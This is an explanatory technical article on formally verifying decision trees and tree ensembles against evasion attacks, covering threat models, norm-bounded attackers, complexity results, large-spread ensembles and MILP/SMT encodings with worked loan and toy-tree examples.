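# Verifying decision trees and tree ensembles against evasion attacks: which attackers each method can express

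## Tree classifiers, evasion attacks and what a verifier proves

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by a series of threshold tests on its features, such as whether an applicant's income is at most 30,000. A tree ensemble combines many trees into one prediction; random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the common kinds. Both suit tabular data, where each input is a row of named values. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites studies in which tree ensembles outperform deep neural networks on such data. Records about people are usually tabular, so tree models often help to decide things like loans.

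An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier gives a wrong answer. For example, a married loan applicant who guesses that the model favours unmarried people may claim to be unmarried. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, lists evasion as one of three classes of attack on predictive AI. According to the OECD's summary, the other two are poisoning, which corrupts the training, and attacks on privacy.

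Formal verification of a tree model tries to prove that no attacker of a stated kind can succeed. The available methods differ in speed, exactness, and which attackers a user can specify.

### Threshold tests and leaf boxes

An input x is a list of numbers (x1, …, xd), one for each feature. Each internal node of a tree compares one feature's value with a threshold. The input goes left if the value is at most the threshold and right otherwise. The leaf it reaches holds the label.

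*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) uses a small example tree with two features, x1 and x2, and two labels, +1 and −1. The root tests whether x2 ≤ 10, and any input that fails gets +1. If the input passes, the tree tests whether x1 ≤ 5 and assigns +1 if so and −1 if not. The input (6,8) therefore gets −1, since 8 ≤ 10 but 6 > 5, while (5,8) gets +1.

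The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these boxes in one pass down the tree. The root's box contains every input. Each test changes only one interval. The left child keeps the part up to and including the threshold, and the right child keeps the part above it. In the example, the test x2 ≤ 10 cuts the plane into a lower and an upper half, and x1 ≤ 5 then cuts only the lower half.

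| Leaf box | x1 | x2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | (−∞, 5] | (−∞, 10] | +1 |
| B2 | (5, ∞) | (−∞, 10] | −1 |
| B3 | (−∞, ∞) | (10, ∞) | +1 |

As the brackets indicate, B1 includes the x1 value 5 but not 5.001, so an attacker who starts from (6,8) and changes x1 must lower it all the way to 5.

The three boxes cover the plane without overlapping, and all inputs in one box get the same label. An attacker can therefore change the prediction on (6,8) exactly when the set of inputs within the attacker's reach intersects B1 or B3. Checking this takes two intersection tests instead of infinitely many predictions. The difficulty of each test depends on the shape of the attacker's set. If the set is a box, the test takes one comparison of intervals per feature, but other shapes can take much more work.

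A tree's leaf regions are boxes when each test uses a single feature, as in common implementations such as scikit-learn and CatBoost. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) note in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that a test may in general combine several features, which gives the regions slanted or curved edges. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) defines a tree as a finite partition of the input space with one output value for each part, without restricting the shape of the parts.

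### Votes and sums

A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random part of the data and features. Boosting trains them in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Once training is over, the difference between the two hardly matters to a verifier. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write both as

f(x) = p(t₁(x) + … + t_K(x)),

where t₁ to t_K are the trees and p is a final step: division by K for a forest that averages, and nothing at all for a boosted model. The predicted class is the one with the largest output. With two classes and one number per leaf, the sign of the sum decides.

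Some forests take a majority vote instead. A vote also fits the formula if each leaf outputs a 1 for its own class and a 0 for every other class, because the sum then counts the votes. But a verifier that can only count votes can get boosted trees wrong. If three boosted trees output +0.2, +0.2 and −0.9 on an input, a majority vote gives +1, but the sum is −0.5, so the model predicts −1.

Leaf boxes carry over to ensembles, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, and inputs that reach the same combination of leaves get the same prediction. If we add a second tree to the example, with the single test x1 ≤ 7, its two boxes combine with B1, B2 and B3 in six ways. One combination is empty because no x1 is both at most 5 and above 7, which leaves five regions. K trees of n leaves each have up to n^K combinations. For 100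 trees of 8 leaves, that is more than 10^90, too many to list, although many will be empty. Chen and colleagues verify a single tree in time proportional to its size, but the same problem for ensembles is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

### Attack sets, stability and robustness

In verification, an attacker is a function A that assigns to each input x an attack set A(x), which contains every input the attacker can turn x into. The set includes x itself, since the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The rule that determines A(x) is the threat model. It may be, for instance, a limit on the distance from x, or a list of permitted changes, each with a numerical weight.

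Attack sets are usually too large to check one input at a time. An attacker who can flip 20 yes-or-no features can turn each input into 2^20 versions, about a million, and one who can shift a continuous value even slightly can produce infinitely many.

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives the two standard definitions. A classifier is stable on x if it makes the same prediction for every member of A(x). It is robust on x if it is stable on x and its prediction on x is correct. Suppose an attacker can only lower the first feature, by any amount up to 1. The example tree then behaves as follows on four test inputs (the correct labels are invented, except that of (6,8)).

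| Input | Correct label | Prediction | Predictions within A(x) | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,8) | −1 | −1 | −1 and +1 | no | no |
| (7,8) | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes | yes |
| (3,4) | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes | yes |
| (9,9) | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes | no |

On (9,9) the tree is stable and wrong. The extreme case of this is a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1. No attacker can ever change its prediction, so it is stable on every input under every threat model, and it is useless. Its robustness is another matter: it is robust only on (3,4) and (9,9), where +1 happens to be correct. (That is two inputs out of four, no worse than the tree. Four inputs are a very small test set.)

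The loss under attack measures a classifier's errors when each test input is replaced by the most damaging member of its attack set and keeps its original correct label. The tree's ordinary error rate on the four inputs is 0.25, but its loss under attack is 0.5 because (6,8) now fails as well. When the loss is an error rate, it equals 1 minus the share of inputs on which the classifier is robust.

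Keeping the original label assumes that the attack does not change the correct answer. The applicant who lies about her marriage is still married, so the correct answer has not changed. If she really paid off her debts to get the loan, the correct answer might well change, and a threat model that allowed this would then count a correct new prediction as an error.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

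A verifier takes a model, a threat model and usually an input, and reports either that the input is safe or that an attack may exist. It can be wrong in two ways, which have quite different consequences for the user.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an input safe when an attack within the threat model exists. An unsound verifier can lead a user to deploy a model because of a false proof, and the user may discover the error only when someone exploits it. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it never reports a possible attack when none exists. False alarms from an incomplete verifier can make the user retrain or discard a model that was fine, or spend effort checking the alarm by other means. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement for every formal method and completeness as something a tool may give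 up. *Silas* (2019), a tree-ensemble toolkit, was designed for soundness alone, which simplified the verification and allowed it to run in parallel on very large models.

False alarms often come from how the attacker is described. The example tree labels the input (4,11) as +1. Suppose an attacker can raise x1 by 2 or lower x2 by 2, but not both. The attack set is then (4,11), (6,11) and (4,9). The tree labels all three +1, so it is stable at this input. Now suppose a verifier can only handle boxes. The smallest box around the three points runs from 4 to 6 in x1 and from 9 to 11 in x2. It also contains (6,9), which the tree labels −1, so the verifier reports a possible attack. The verifier is sound because the box contains every input the attacker can produce, but this alarm is false because reaching (6,9) would take both changes.

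According to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), the verifier silva encloses the region around an input in a simpler set and collects the leaves that this set can reach. Urban and Miné list the interval version of silva as both sound and complete for ensembles with one-feature tests. The alarm is consistent with completeness, because if the threat model is the box, then (6,9) is a permitted attack and the alarm is correct. Completeness is always relative to the attack set given to the verifier, which may differ from the one the user had in mind.

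A sound verifier is still useful when it raises false alarms, because counting every alarm as an error gives an upper bound on the loss under attack. For example, a false alarm on (7,8) in the table above would raise the bound to 0.75, while the true loss under attack is 0.5.

Both guarantees have limits. Urban and Miné point out that a tool may be sound only for idealised arithmetic, which uses real numbers instead of a computer's rounded ones. If a boosted model's sum is very close to zero, rounding could determine its sign. Completeness is defined with the words "given enough time", and that time can be long. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) recorded verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and found that the time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted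 trees.

A successful attack proves that a prediction can be changed, since anyone can run the classifier on the altered input and check, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the prediction is safe. In the example of (6,8) and the attacker who can lower x1 by up to 1, the prediction changes only if x1 becomes exactly 5. A search that draws random values between 5 and 6 will practically never hit that point, so it could try a million inputs and get −1 each time. Chen and colleagues describe the difference between attacks and verifiers in terms of the smallest change that flips a prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of this change, while a verifier gives its exact size or a lower bound, which rules out attacks that make smaller changes.

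### Three senses of expressiveness

Authors who call their verifier more expressive than another may mean any of three things.

The attackers a method can express may mean the attack sets that a user can state. One method accepts only distances, another only boxes, and others accept attackers with a budget or attackers written as programs. A box-only method could not exactly state the attack set of the attacker with time for one change, so it had to use a larger set.

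They may mean the property under test. Stability on x concerns a single starting input. *Beyond Robustness* also requires stability at every point in a neighbourhood of x, which is an infinite set of starting inputs, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define robustness over the whole input space. Other properties compare pairs of inputs with no fixed starting point. For example, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) studies how far chosen features can sway the output. These categories can overlap. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* treats individual fairness, roughly the demand that similar people get the same decision, as a form of stability, and checks it with silva rather than a new verifier.

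Or they may mean the models that the verifier accepts. A model may be a single tree or an ensemble, an ensemble may combine its trees' outputs by voting or by summing, and each test in a tree may use one feature or several.

On each of these points, a tool can support less than the method it implements. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese present a method for any attacker that can be written as an imperative program, and they explain how it would extend from single trees to ensembles. Their tool, TreeCert, analyses one decision tree, given a budget and a file of rewriting rules (permitted changes to one feature, each with a condition and a cost). They left ensembles to future work as "essentially an engineering effort". Their *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2022) presents a successor, ML-Cert, which adds logistic regression and neural networks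 with one hidden layer. Silva has a similar gap. Urban and Miné describe its framework as open to any abstract domain (a family of simpler sets that can enclose the real one), but the implementation they review uses intervals. The framework may therefore be able to express an attacker that the silva program cannot.

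## Attackers bounded by a distance

The simplest way to state a threat model is to choose a distance and a number k. The attack set A(x) is then a norm ball, the set of all inputs z whose distance from x is at most k. Four distances are common. In the table, δᵢ = zᵢ − xᵢ is the change to feature i.

| Distance | Size of the change | What the attacker may do to a row of data |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many δᵢ differ from 0 | change up to k entries, each to any value |
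| L1 | sum of the δᵢ, ignoring signs | change any entries, if the amounts add up to at most k |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the δᵢ² | change any entries, if the squared amounts add up to at most k² |
| L∞ | the largest δᵢ, ignoring signs | change every entry at once, each by up to k |

A change of 3 to one feature and 4 to another has size 2 under L0, 7 under L1, 5 under L2 and 4 under L∞. For the same bound k, the L2 ball contains the L1 ball, and the L∞ ball contains both. A proof of stability against an L∞ attacker therefore also covers L1 and L2 attackers with that k. It doesn't cover L0 attackers, who can change a feature by any amount.

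*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses the distance between the original and altered inputs to measure the attacker's effort. L0 favours a few changes of any size, while L∞ favours small changes to all features. If every feature is a yes-or-no value, these differences mostly disappear. L1 then equals L0, the number of changed features, L2 is the square root of that number, and L∞ is 1 for any two different inputs.

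### A loan application

One example is an application with age 42, income 28,000 and marital status 1 (married). An L∞ attacker with k = 1 can change the income by only one unit of currency, which is pointless, but can also change the marital status from 1 to 0, which may be decisive. With k = 1,000, the attacker can tell a plausible lie about income, but can also claim to be 1,042 years old. L1 and L2 have the same problem because they combine changes in years with changes in money. L0 avoids the problem of units because it only counts the changed entries, but it doesn't limit the size of each change. With k = 1, the attacker can claim an income of ten million, and with k = 3, the attacker can submit any application.

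Rescaling solves the problem of units. Suppose the attacker can shift the age by 2 years, the income by 1,000 and the marital status by 1. If the user divides each feature by its own limit, the L∞ ball with k = 1 matches these limits exactly. In the original units, it is a box centred on x with a different width for each feature. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, 2025) verified a property of this form, dividing each feature by its standard deviation. This requires no knowledge of the attacker, but it works badly for marital status. A 0-or-1 feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so changing it moves x by at least 2 standard deviations, and a ball that allows this change also lets the income move by 2 standard deviations.

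The attacker may be unable to change some features at all. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* sets the distance to infinity whenever an attack would have to change one of them. For L0, Kantchelian and colleagues allow a separate weight for each feature, so changing age can count for more than changing marital status.

Rescaling and weights can't express a change that is possible in only one direction. An applicant for a subsidised loan with an income ceiling can hide a second job, but she can't produce payslips for money she never earned, so her stated income can only go down. A norm ball is symmetric, so if her true income is 28,000 and the ball contains 25,000, it also contains 31,000. If the model's prediction changes above 30,000, the verifier will report an attack she can't carry out. Setting the distance to infinity for increases would remove this false alarm, but the attack set would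 no longer be a norm ball, so it couldn't be entered into a tool that accepts only a norm and a value of k.

### One tree: the distance to each leaf box

For a single tree, the exact method of Chen and colleagues measures how far x is from every leaf box with a different label. Suppose a leaf box has the interval (lᵢ, rᵢ] for feature i. The smallest change that moves xᵢ into this interval has size

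- εᵢ = 0 if xᵢ is already inside,
- εᵢ = xᵢ − rᵢ if xᵢ is above rᵢ,
- εᵢ = lᵢ − xᵢ if xᵢ is at or below lᵢ.

The L∞ distance from x to a leaf's box is the largest of the εᵢ. The smallest such distance, over all leaves whose label differs from the prediction on x, is the size of the smallest change that can flip the prediction.

The example tree labels the input (6,8) as −1, and two of its leaf boxes have the label +1. Box B1 requires x1 ≤ 5 and x2 ≤ 10, so ε = (1, 0) and the distance is 1. Box B3 requires x2 > 10, so ε = (0, 2) and the distance is 2. The smallest L∞ change that flips the label is therefore 1, which gives (5,8), and the tree is stable at (6,8) for every k below 1.

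Since B3 does not include x2 = 10, the attacker must raise x2 by slightly more than 2 to enter it. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the smallest step the computer can represent in such cases. Without this step, a verifier can raise a false alarm when k exactly equals the distance.

Only the last part of the calculation depends on the norm. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same per-feature changes give the shortest distance to a box under every norm. The choice of norm makes no difference on (6,8), because the smallest attack changes one feature by 1. It matters on (4,11), which the tree labels +1, because the attacker must change both features. To reach B2, the only box labelled −1, the attacker must raise x1 above 5 and lower x2 to 10.

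| Norm | Smallest change that flips (4,11) |
|---|---|
| L0 | 2 |
| L1 | just over 2 |
| L2 | just over 1.41 |
| L∞ | just over 1 |

With k = 1.5, an L2 or L∞ attacker succeeds here and an L0 or L1 attacker fails.

If the tree has n nodes and the data have d features, storing a full box for every node takes time proportional to n × d. Chen and colleagues reduce this to n for L∞ by measuring the distance during the walk down the tree, updating only the tested feature's contribution after each test. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* extends this to the other norms. Under L1, for example, the algorithm subtracts the feature's old contribution and adds the new one.

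### Why ensembles are harder

The single-tree method doesn't carry over to ensembles, because attacks on different trees can be incompatible. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three voting trees, the first two of which test feature 1 against the thresholds 10 and 12. The feature's value is 11, and the attacker can shift it by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 makes the first tree wrong, and raising it above 12 makes the second tree wrong. No single value does both, so at least two of the three trees always vote correctly and the ensemble is robust. A verifier that examined each tree separately and counted those that can be fooled would wrongly report the ensemble as vulnerable.

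Finding out which attacks are compatible can be extremely slow. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

The reduction turns a formula with m clauses into m trees. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means true. Each tree tests the variables of one clause. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false, and its leaf has the value −m. All other leaves have the value +1. The trees sum to m if an input satisfies every clause, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if it violates any. Some input therefore gives a positive sum exactly when the formula has a solution.

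This argument shows that finding any input with the other prediction is as hard as 3-SAT, even with no limit on distance. The problem is therefore hard under any norm, at least when k is large enough for the ball to include every combination of true and false. Checking a proposed attack takes one run of the model, so the problem is in NP. The proof concerns the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles from ordinary training may be easier, and they solve the problem exactly with a general-purpose solver.

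### A shared budget makes a knapsack

The 3-SAT proof uses trees with up to three tests on a path. Wang and colleagues studied ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. For these ensembles, exact verification takes polynomial time under L0 and L∞ but is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and ∞, which includes L1 and L2.

Stumps are simpler because each one tests only one feature. All the stumps that test feature i combine into one function gᵢ(xᵢ), and the output of the ensemble is g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Suppose the output is positive and the attacker wants to make it negative. An L∞ attacker may shift every feature by up to k, so the verifier finds the lowest value of each gᵢ within that range and adds these values up. An L0 attacker may change up to k features to any value, so the verifier finds the largest drop that each feature can cause and subtracts the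 k largest drops from the output.

Under an L1 or L2 bound, an attacker who changes one feature a lot can change the others less. For example, an ensemble might have an output of +12 and three stumps, each testing a different feature.

| Feature | Change needed to cross the threshold | Drop in the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

An L∞ attacker with k = 6 crosses all three thresholds and lowers the output by 23. An L0 attacker with k = 2 changes A and one other feature, which lowers it by 16. An L1 attacker with k = 10 cannot cross all three thresholds. Feature A gives the largest drop per unit of change, but crossing its threshold uses 6 of the 10 units. The remaining 4 are too few to cross another, so the output stays positive at 3. Crossing the thresholds for B and C instead uses exactly 10 units and lowers the output by 14, to −2. A verifier would be unsound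 if it assumed that the attacker starts with the feature that gives the largest drop per unit, because it would report this input as safe.

This is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues show that every knapsack problem can take this form. They give each item its own feature and its own stump. For an item with weight w and value v, the attacker must change the feature by w^(1/p) to cross the threshold, which lowers the output by v. The distance limit k is the p-th root of the weight limit. Since an Lp distance adds up p-th powers, the attacker stays within k exactly when the selected items stay within the weight limit. A fast exact verifier for L1 or L2 would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. The construction doesn't work for L0, where every item would weigh 1, or for L∞, where weights do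 not add up.

Wang and colleagues also offer a faster method for these norms that is sound but incomplete. It divides the budget into small steps and rounds in the attacker's favour.

### Ensembles designed for verification

In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues proposed training only ensembles that are easy to verify, rather than looking for a faster verifier for every ensemble. They call this approach verifiable learning. Their ensembles are large-spread, meaning that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

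In a large-spread ensemble, a change to one feature can affect only one tree. Under L1, L2 and L∞ the attacker can move a feature by at most k, so they can cross only thresholds within k of its original value. The definition requires thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart, so two trees can't both have a threshold that close. For example, suppose k = 2 and two trees have thresholds of 12 and 17 on the same feature. From a value of 14 the attacker can cross only the first, from 16 only the second, and from 15 neither. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features, and the attacker can combine them without conflict.

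The condition is stricter for L0. An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough and, under the definition, two trees cannot test the same feature. With the three features of the loan application, such an ensemble could have at most three trees that test a feature.

The definition of large-spread includes the value of k, so the user has to choose the attacker before training. An ensemble trained for one k is also large-spread for any smaller k under the same norm, but a stronger attacker may require a new model.

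For an ensemble of m voting trees, with m odd, the verifier first finds the smallest change that makes each tree wrong. It sorts these changes by size, takes the smallest (m + 1)/2, which is just enough for a majority, and computes their combined size. The sizes add up under L0 and L1, their squares add up under L2, and only the largest counts under L∞. If the result is at most k, an attack exists. This takes O(N + m log m) time under every norm, where N is the total number of nodes. The verifier doesn't have to solve a knapsack problem because every vote counts the same, so the attacker can do no better than to pick the trees that need the smallest changes.

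In a boosted ensemble, the trees contribute different amounts to the output, so small perturbations may achieve little. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* illustrates this with a tree that outputs 0.2 on the input (9.1, 0.1). Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to 0.3, while adding 5 to the second raises it to 0.8. Which change is better for the attacker depends on the other trees and the remaining perturbation budget.

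Under L∞, attacking one tree still leaves the attacker's budget for the others unchanged, so the verifier adds up the damage from the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree. This takes time proportional to N. For the other norms, it solves a knapsack problem in which the attacker may choose at most one leaf per tree. It fills in a table with one row per tree and one column for each budget from 0 to k. The entry in row i and column q is the greatest damage that the attacker can do to the first i trees with a budget of q. Leaving tree i alone gives the entry directly above. Moving the input to a leaf that uses c of the budget gives that leaf's damage plus the entry in row i − 1 and column q − c. The verifier records the largest of these values. The last entry shows whether the attacker can do enough damage to flip the prediction.

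Under L0 the costs are whole numbers, but under L1 and L2 they can be fractions. The verifier then multiplies them by a power of ten to make them whole, and each extra decimal place makes the table ten times as wide. The running time is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it grows with the size of a number and not just with its length in digits. The user can keep the table small by rounding costs down and the budget up, but this causes occasional false alarms.

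Calzavara and colleagues state that the problem remains NP-hard for large-spread boosted ensembles under L0, L1 and L2. For L1 and L2, this already follows from the stumps of Wang and colleagues, which form a large-spread ensemble because each stump tests a different feature.

The claim appears to be mistaken for L0. The proof represents a whole number s by a tree with a chain of s tests, so a ten-digit number requires a tree with billions of nodes. A valid proof would have to construct its trees in polynomial time. The paper's own algorithm is also evidence against the claim. The paper calls it pseudo-polynomial because k could be very large, but an L0 attacker never needs a k greater than the number of features. With that limit, the table's size and the running time are both polynomial in the size of the model and the data.

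| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Sum of one-test trees | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Any ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Large-spread, voting | N + m log m | N + m log m | N + m log m |
| Large-spread, boosted | linear | polynomial, by the argument above | NP-hard, pseudo-polynomial |

### The cost in accuracy and the gain in time

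Restricting the thresholds could make a model less accurate. The 2023 training algorithm starts with an ordinary random forest, selects trees that overlap little, and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. It had to move thresholds because any two trees from the ordinary forests violated the condition. The 2025 algorithm modifies LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees.

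The table compares the accuracy, without an attack, of models trained against L∞ attackers. The forests have 101 trees with a depth of up to 6, and the boosted models have whatever size worked best. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are image datasets, each reduced here to two classes. Webspam is for spam detection and REWEMA is for malware detection.

| Dataset and k | Forest: ordinary, large-spread | Boosted: ordinary, large-spread |
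|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.015 | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| Webspam, 0.0006 | 0.94, 0.85 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| REWEMA, 0.015 | 0.98, 0.88 | not tested |

The forests lose up to 0.10. The boosted models lose nothing in the L∞ tests and at most 0.03 under L0 and L1, where their largest losses are on Webspam. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosted models lose less because each tree is trained to correct the errors of earlier ones.

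The large-spread models were also usually more robust. On Fashion-MNIST with k = 0.015, the share of test inputs on which the forest is robust rose from about 0.51 for the ordinary model to 0.89 for the large-spread one. An exception was the boosted model on the same data with an L1 attacker and k = 0.15, where the share fell from 0.72 to 0.66.

Verification is often much faster for large-spread ensembles. CARVE, the 2023 verifier, checked a large-spread forest on the whole MNIST test set in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. Silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and gave no answer for 190 inputs, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB per input. Boosted models were timed on 500 test inputs. On Fashion-MNIST with k = 0.015, the new verifier CARVE-GBM took 4 seconds and Silva took 3,448. On Webspam under L0, CARVE-GBM took 2 seconds, compared with 902 for an exact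 method that uses a general-purpose solver. Silva was faster on MNIST with k = 0.01, taking 1 second against 13, and the paper gives no clear explanation. The older tools verified ordinary ensembles in all of these comparisons, so the results measure the benefit of changing both the model and the verifier. They don't help someone who must verify an existing ensemble.

Training can take longer in return. The slowest forest, on Webspam, took 1,835 seconds, although most took under three minutes.

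These four datasets have between 254 and 784 features, which makes it easier to keep trees from sharing features. A loan dataset would probably have far fewer. The closest evidence comes from two Twitter spam datasets with 15 and 25 features, on which the large-spread boosted models lost at most 0.02 in accuracy. But the restrictions on those models were often milder than a full L0 condition. In one test, the attacker could change only one named feature, so the trees could share all the others.

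## Encoding the model for a solver

For ensembles that are not large-spread, a common exact approach is to describe the model and the attacker as constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. The solver searches for an attack, which is an altered version x′ of the input x that the attacker can produce and that changes the prediction. If the solver proves that no attack exists, the model is stable on x.

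Researchers have used two kinds of solver. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula that can include arithmetic and decides whether any values of its variables make it true.

### The mixed-integer program

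The MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues has one variable for each distinct threshold test and one for each leaf. It has no variables for the altered feature values because an ensemble's output depends only on which tests x′ passes.

The example tree illustrates the encoding, with a second tree added to show how the program handles an ensemble. Suppose the second tree outputs +0.5 if x1 ≤ 7 and −0.5 otherwise. On (6,8) the two trees' outputs sum to −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the prediction is −1. The variables a, b and c stand for the tests x1 ≤ 5, x1 ≤ 7 and x2 ≤ 10, and each is 1 if x′ passes the test and 0 if it fails. Similarly, l1, l2 and l3 stand for the leaves B1, B2 and B3, and m1 and m2 stand for the two leaves of the second tree. Each leaf variable is 1 if x′ reaches that leaf.

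| Purpose | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Tests on the same feature agree | a ≤ b |
| x′ reaches one leaf in each tree | l1 + l2 + l3 = 1 and m1 + m2 = 1 |
| Leaves agree with the root tests | l1 + l2 = c = 1 − l3 and m1 = b = 1 − m2 |
| Leaves agree with the inner test | l1 ≤ a ≤ 1 − l2 |
| The prediction changes | l1 − l2 + l3 + 0.5m1 − 0.5m2 ≥ 0 |

The first constraint holds because any value that is at most 5 is also at most 7. Such constraints prevent the solver from combining incompatible attacks on different trees. In the earlier example of three voting trees, an input that passes the test at 10 must also pass the test at 12, so the solver can't find an input that both trees misclassify.

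Every input reaches the root of each tree, so the root constraints are equations. The constraints for the inner test x1 ≤ 5 are inequalities because an input with x2 > 10 never reaches that test. For such an input, l1 and l2 are both 0, and a can take either value.

Only a, b and c have to be declared as whole numbers, because their values force every leaf variable to be 0 or 1. This affects speed because MILP solvers usually start by allowing fractions, then pick a variable that should be whole and try its possible values in separate branches. They discard a branch once it can't improve on the best solution so far. Kantchelian and colleagues leave the leaf variables continuous so that the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

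The objective is the distance between x and x′. As with a single tree, the smallest attack moves each feature to the nearest point in its interval, so the distance to each interval is a constant. From x1 = 6, the distance is 1 to the interval up to 5, 0 to the interval between 5 and 7, and just over 1 to the interval above 7. The expression 1 + a − b gives all three distances if we round the last one to 1. For x2 = 8, the distance is 2(1 − c).

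| Norm | What the solver minimises |
|---|---|
| L0 | (1 + a − b) + (1 − c) |
| L1 | (1 + a − b) + 2(1 − c) |
| L2 (squared) | (1 + a − b) + 4(1 − c) |
| L∞ | a new variable t, with 1 + a − b ≤ t and 2(1 − c) ≤ t |

Under L1, L2 and L∞, the best solution is a = b = c = 1. It corresponds to the attack (5,8), which has distance 1 and raises the sum to 1.5. Under L0, raising x2 above 10 is equally good because it also changes only one feature. Where an interval excludes its endpoint, Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001 to the distance, which is about the solver's numerical tolerance.

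To check only whether the model is stable for a given k, a user can replace the objective with the constraint that the distance is at most k. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* says this may be much easier than finding the smallest attack.

The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the model's size, but the solving time can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Gurobi found the smallest attacks on 100 images for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a forest of 80 trees with depths of up to 22. They then trained a second boosted model, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, on images with up to 28 altered pixels. Gurobi was still searching for attacks on this model after a day on a six-core machine.

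For the second model, they therefore reported the best attack found within an hour. These attacks changed more pixels (L0) than those on the first model, but they were smaller under L1, L2 and L∞. Since they give only upper bounds on the smallest change that evades the model, they show that the second model was weaker under L1, L2 and L∞, but they don't prove that it was stronger under L0.

### One formula per leaf

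The SMT tool VeriGB, which Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues present in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), keeps the altered feature values as variables. It writes one formula for each leaf, made up of the tests on the path to the leaf and the leaf's value. With w for the output of the example tree, the formulas are:

- B1: x2′ ≤ 10 and x1′ ≤ 5 and w = +1
- B2: x2′ ≤ 10 and x1′ > 5 and w = −1
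- B3: x2′ > 10 and w = +1

The formula for the tree is "B1 or B2 or B3". Exactly one of the three can be true, because the leaf boxes cover the plane without overlapping. The second tree has a similar formula for its output v. VeriGB joins the tree formulas with "and" and adds the equation out = w + v. It doesn't need a constraint like a ≤ b, because the solver can derive x1′ ≤ 7 from x1′ ≤ 5.

To prove stability, VeriGB asks the solver for a counterexample. It adds the negation of the property, which is that x′ lies within the permitted distance and gets a different prediction. For (6,8) and an L∞ attacker with k = 1, this means

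5 ≤ x1′ ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ x2′ ≤ 9 and out > 0.

The input (5,8) satisfies the whole formula, so the model is not stable. With k = 0.5, x1′ must be at least 5.5, so no solution exists and the model is stable. For a model that predicts a number, such as a price, stability means that the output changes by no more than a chosen amount δ.

VeriGB shortens the formula by removing leaves that the attacker can't reach. With k = 1, x2′ is at most 9, so VeriGB removes B3. It also removes the leaf for x1 > 7 in the second tree, leaving three of the five leaves. Under L∞, VeriGB can find unreachable leaves by comparing each threshold on the path with the attacker's range, which it can do while writing the formula, without calling the solver.

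VeriGB also runs several queries in parallel. A boosted classifier with c classes has a separate sum of trees for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum. If the prediction on x is class 3, VeriGB runs one query for each of the other c − 1 classes to check whether some permitted x′ gives that class a larger sum than class 3. If one query finds such an input, VeriGB stops the others. If none does, the model is stable at x.

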